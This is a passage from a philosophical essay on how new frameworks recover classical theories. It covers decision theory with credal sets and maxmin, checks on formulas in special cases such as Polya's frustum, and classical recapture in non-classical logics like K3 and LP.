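A published proof is closer to Lange's alternating flips than to Maher's irregular ones, because readers can inspect how the result follows. They still can't see which definitions the theorist tried and abandoned, so the history of those attempts remains relevant, though it may be hard to reconstruct. According to *State of the field*, philosophers have repeatedly reexamined famous cases, including Fresnel's wave theory, without agreeing on whether scientists at the time gave novel predictions special weight.

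### What counts as "used" in a mathematical framework?

In physics, a theorist can often point to the measurement that fixed a parameter. It is harder to identify what a theorist used to build a framework in decision theory, because everyone who designs one has learned expected utility. The formula for the maxmin rule even includes expected utility.

Worrall's test can give different results for different derivations of the same framework. A derivation from the maxmin formula uses the classical theory as an input, whereas one from Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms needs only preferences between acts and reaches expected utilities at the end. But those axioms are weakened versions of the classical ones, so one could fairly say either that the second derivation uses the classical theory or that it doesn't need it.

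We can avoid this dispute by changing a contested part of the framework and checking whether the recovery survives. If we reverse uncertainty aversion, we still recover the classical theory when the credal set has one member, so the recovery cannot support uncertainty aversion, whatever Gilboa and Schmeidler intended. If Vafa's count had given a value of c twice as large, the entropy would have been about 41% too high, with no parameter available to correct it. In loop quantum gravity, physicists revised the way they counted states, and the required value of γ rose from 0.237 to 0.274. They recovered the factor of 1/4 with both counts.

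## What is an easy recovery still good for?

A recovery that the construction guarantees gives no reason to believe a framework, but it can still help the people who build and use it. For example, checking for the recovery can catch mistakes in the definitions, algebra or code, as in Aryal and colleagues' bandit test.

### Checking a formula on special cases

In *How to solve it*, Polya advises students to test a general formula on cases they already understand. One of his examples is the volume of a pyramid with a square base and its top cut off parallel to the base. Let a be the side of the base, b the side of the top and h the height. If b = a, the solid is a box with volume ha². If b = 0, it is a complete pyramid with volume ha²/3.

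The area of a trapezoid is h(a + b)/2, so by analogy someone might guess that the volume of a truncated square pyramid is h(a² + b²)/2. Harvard University's *The frustrum* calls this guess tempting because it is right when b = a. But it is wrong when b = 0, where it gives ha²/2 instead of the full pyramid's volume, ha²/3.

| Formula | Result if b = a | Result if b = 0 | Volume for a = 4, b = 2, h = 3 |
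|---|---|---|---|
| h(a² + ab + b²)/3 (correct) | ha² | ha²/3 | 28 |
| h(a² + b²)/2 | ha² | ha²/2 (wrong) | 30 |
| h(a² + 2b²)/3 | ha² | ha²/3 | 24 |

The last formula passes both checks but is still wrong. Turning the solid upside down swaps a and b without changing the volume, but this formula's answer changes from 24 to 36.

One wrong special case refutes a general formula, but how much a correct one supports it depends on which alternatives remain. If we have independent reasons to think the volume has the form h(pa² + qab + rb²), then the case b = 0 gives p = 1/3, turning the solid over gives r = p, and the case b = a gives p + q + r = 1, so q is also 1/3. These checks eliminate every formula of that form except the correct one. Designers of decision theories have far more freedom, as the twelve frameworks for credal sets showed.

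Polya also thinks that verifying a general statement in an extreme case can be strong evidence, "just because the prospect of refutation was strong". He reasons that people who invent generalizations tend to overlook extreme cases. But the classical theory is the case that the designer of a new decision theory is least likely to overlook.

### Which mistakes can the check expose?

As the bandit test showed, a check at the classical setting misses any mistake that has no effect there, but it can catch others. Suppose a programmer implementing the free-energy model puts a minus sign in front of the utility. As β grows, the agent settles on the worst act, so the zero-temperature check catches the error.

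Suppose instead that the programmer adds the information cost where the model subtracts it. The agent then gets a bonus for departing from its default. If the default is uniform, settling on any single act earns the largest bonus, so the agent picks the best act with certainty at every positive β. This program passes the zero-temperature check more exactly than the correct one does. A check near β = 0, where the agent should follow its default, would catch the error.

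A test can catch more mistakes if it compares values and not just decisions. After the high barometer reading, the walker's weights are 0.1 for rain and 0.3 for dry weather. If the program doesn't divide them by 0.4, it computes a value of 2 for taking the umbrella and 3 for leaving it, instead of 5 and 7.5. The walker leaves the umbrella at home either way, so a test that compares only decisions would miss this mistake.

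### Translating new terms into old ones

Polya observes that checking a formula on familiar cases links its details to facts the student already knows. A recovery can do the same for an unfamiliar formalism. An infradistribution with one minimal point has λ = 1 and b = 0, which leaves only a probability distribution. A reader who knows Bayesian decision theory can start from that case and ask what changes when the set has more minimal points.

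The translation can be ambiguous, because one classical term may correspond to several new ones. In the earlier example of Ellsberg's second urn, red has a lowest value of 0.4 and a highest of 0.6, and both equal the classical probability only when the range shrinks to the single value 0.5. The recovery therefore doesn't determine which should keep the name "probability". If an author gives it to the lowest value, the "probabilities" of red and black add up to 0.8 instead of 1.

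The zero-temperature limit constrains the meaning of "utility" even less. If an agent chooses among acts with utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0, cubing the utilities gives 1, 0.512 and 0. The order is the same, so the agent makes the same choice at zero temperature. But at β = 5, cubing raises the Boltzmann probability of the best act from 0.73 to 0.91. The author therefore has to explain separately what the distances between utilities mean.

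### Keeping the classical theorems

If the recovery is exact, every theorem about classical agents still holds at the classical setting without a new proof. One such theorem is that free information never lowers the expected utility of a Bayesian agent's best plan. If the walker takes the umbrella without reading the barometer, the expected utility is 5. Planning to take it after a low reading and leave it after a high one raises this to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 6.

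This theorem can fail for an agent that has a credal set and updates each member separately. Suppose the agent can choose between $45 and a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. Under the maxmin rule the bet is worth $50, so the agent takes it. Now suppose that, before the agent chooses, someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's second urn and offers to say whether the results "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black. If they match, the probability of heads equals the probability of red, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. If they don't match, it equals the probability of black, which has the same range. Either answer lowers the value of the bet to $40, so the agent takes the $45. Since it valued the bet at $50 before hearing the answer, it would have done better by that standard not to listen.

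Someone who adopts credal sets can therefore keep the theorem for problems with known odds, but has to check whether it holds for other problems. A limit recovery gives less, because classical theorems may hold only approximately before the limit. For example, a Boltzmann agent at any finite β sometimes picks an act that is worse than another in every state, which a classical agent never does.

Exact recovery also shows that adopting a framework need not change any decision where the classical conditions hold. A user who distrusts the new parameter can leave it at its classical value. This is reassuring to someone who already has a reason to try the framework, but it doesn't provide that reason, since the letter-count theory is equally safe at θ = 0.

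### Classical recapture in logic

Philosophers of logic have had a parallel debate about recovery. Here the established theory is classical logic, which includes the law of excluded middle: for every statement A, either A or not A. Applying this law to the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", leads to a contradiction. The sentence must be either true or not true, but if it is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true.

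Some logicians respond by giving up excluded middle as a general law. Critics object that the remaining logic is too weak for mathematics. The usual reply is *classical recapture*, the claim that the weaker logic still permits classical reasoning about statements that cause no trouble.

Fiore and Rosenblatt (2023), in *Recapture Results and Classical Logic*, prove a result of this kind for K3, a logic without excluded middle. They formulate classical and K3 arithmetic, each with a word for truth, as systems that differ in only one rule. If assuming A leads to B, the rule allows a logician to infer that either B holds or A does not. They show that excluded middle for A is enough to restore the rule for A. A logician can therefore turn a classical proof into a K3 proof by assuming excluded middle for the simplest statements in the proof's premises and starting points.

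This recovery looks easy because the logician puts back what K3 removed, but an earlier attempt shows that one can put back too little. A 2013 result by Beall assumed excluded middle only for the simplest parts of the conclusion. Nicolai found that a natural extension of this result fails for theories of truth. In his example, the classical theory proves that its K3 counterpart is consistent. The K3 theory cannot prove this about itself, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, even though the conclusion is pure arithmetic and obeys excluded middle. The failure showed that the classical proof also relied on classical assumptions about truth.

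Woods raises a different objection, that proofs of recapture themselves use classical principles. Fiore and Rosenblatt's proof, for example, assumes that a derivation either uses the extra rule or does not. They reply that this is a harmless instance of excluded middle, about a mathematically definable property, which someone who rejects the general law can still accept.

### What does it cost to put the classical principles back?

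Timothy Williamson, a defender of classical logic, argues in *Semantic Paradoxes and Abductive Methodology* (2017) that revising it has greater drawbacks than proponents of revision typically recognize. He judges logics as scientists judge theories, by their simplicity and strength as well as their fit with the evidence. A weaker logic lets scientists draw fewer conclusions from the same laws. Recapture can restore the lost conclusions by adding a classical principle wherever a proof needs it, but this makes the resulting theory more complicated and ad hoc.

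In *Reflections on Priest's Reflections*, Williamson (2024) applies this criticism to Graham Priest's logic of paradox, LP, which allows some contradictions to be true. In LP, "The butler or the gardener did it" and "The butler didn't do it" do not imply that the gardener did it, because "The butler did it" could be both true and false. Priest says that when LP users reason about consistent subjects, they can restore the classical principle that a contradiction implies everything. Williamson objects that Priest's only test for a consistent subject is whether the principle is safe there.

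Priest also argues that LP is in one sense stronger than classical logic, because its users can reason about everything classical logicians can and more. Williamson answers that this argument is "quite generic". If we remove a basic law from a physical theory, the remaining theory still covers every situation the original did, and its users can temporarily add the missing law. By Priest's reasoning, removing the law would therefore make the theory stronger.

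The same answer applies to the axioms for the maxmin rule. Adding the full independence axiom gives back expected utility. But we could first drop uncertainty aversion, or even all the axioms, and still recover expected utility by restoring whatever is missing. Being able to restore the classical theory therefore can't make a framework stronger. The user also has to state an extra assumption each time, such as that the credal set has one member.

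Fiore and Rosenblatt's defense is compatible with this. They use recapture to answer the charge that K3 makes mathematics impossible. They adopt K3 because it allows a natural account of truth, and they do not claim that this account comes from the recapture theorem. They also propose a general test to address the charge that they choose convenient cases. Excluded middle holds for statements that are *grounded*, which roughly means that facts outside the language of truth settle them. The color of snow settles whether "Snow is white" is true, but no such fact settles the liar sentence.

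The simpler rule of accepting excluded middle for every statement that isn't paradoxical fails because some of those instances contradict each other. Rosenblatt (2020) studied this problem in *Classical recapture and maximality* and concluded that logicians who give up excluded middle have no robust version of recapture. The grounded test is a later and more hopeful proposal.

Credal sets need a similar test. The recovery theorem shows that the framework agrees with the classical theory when the set has one member, but not when an agent should use a one-member set. A user might decide to use one only when the odds are known. That rule would allow a one-member set for Ellsberg's first urn but not the second, and it would stop the user from switching to a single distribution just because they dislike what maxmin recommends.

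Williamson's objection remains even with a principled test. In *Alternative Logics and Applied Mathematics* (2018), he doubts that logicians can confine classical logic to pure mathematics, because scientists apply mathematics to the world. An astronomer using K3 would have to add the premise that statements about planets obey excluded middle. He thinks such premises about language "degrade ordinary explanations in natural science". Fiore and Rosenblatt concede this drawback but answer, "The cost can be paid." I think Williamson is right that recapture doesn't remove the drawback, though a good enough account of truth could still outweigh it.

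Other logicians dispute how widely this drawback applies. Tennant (2022), in *On the Adequacy of a Substructural Logic for Mathematics and Science*, argues that his Classical Core Logic, which drops two standard structural rules, still suffices for classical mathematics and for testing scientific hypotheses. *An Alleged Tension between Non-classical Logics and Applied Classical Mathematics* (2023) argues that physicists can apply classical mathematics to quantum phenomena while using quantum logic to reason about those phenomena. If these replies succeed, critics have to assess the drawbacks of each framework separately.

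### When is failing to recover acceptable?

Some authors decline to recover the classical theory. Fiore and Rosenblatt note that some intuitionists, who reject excluded middle as a general law, study logic without classical reasoning and accept that mathematics has to change.

An intuitionist can reject a classical proof and still accept its result. One example is the classical proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let x be √2 raised to the power √2. If x is rational, it is an example. If x is irrational, then x raised to the power √2 is an example, because it equals 2. An intuitionist rejects this proof because it relies on excluded middle and doesn't establish which case holds. But the result can be proved without excluded middle, since 2 × log₂ 3 is irrational and √2 raised to that power is exactly 3.

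Other classical theorems hold constructively only in a weaker form. Classically, a continuous function that is negative at one end of an interval and positive at the other is exactly zero somewhere between. Constructive mathematicians instead prove that they can find a point where the function is as close to zero as they like. They can tell readers which result they have given up and what replaces it.

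Failure to recover the classical advice is also acceptable where that advice is in dispute. In Newcomb's problem, causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes and evidential decision theory recommends taking one, so no framework can agree with both. But both theories recommend that the walker take the umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6, so the dispute over Newcomb's problem does not excuse a framework that gives different advice in the umbrella case.

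An author may instead give up a classical axiom on purpose. An easy recovery is still useful then, because it shows readers that the disagreement with the classical theory comes from the missing axiom and not from a mistake elsewhere. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, for example, restoring full independence brings back expected utility exactly.

The author should also give a reason for dropping the axiom and explain how far the new advice differs from the old. Under the maxmin rule, for example, the value of a $100 bet on either color rises steadily to the classical $50 as the range of probabilities around one half narrows.

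Someone who defends rating acts by their worst possible outcome would have more to explain. Under that rule, leaving the umbrella is worth 10 if rain is impossible but 0 if its probability is one in a million, which violates continuity. The rule also violates independence, because it rates a half chance of 10 and a half chance of 5 as equally good when the other outcome is 0 in both cases. At one in a million, the walker gives up almost 5 units of expected utility by carrying the umbrella. The defender can't justify this by saying that getting wet is unpleasant, because the utilities already include that.

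An author should also say whether the departure was intended. If a theorist sets out to recover expected utility, fails, and then says that expected utility was wrong in that case, readers have reason to suspect that this is an excuse. The theorist can answer them by arguing against the classical result without relying on the new framework.
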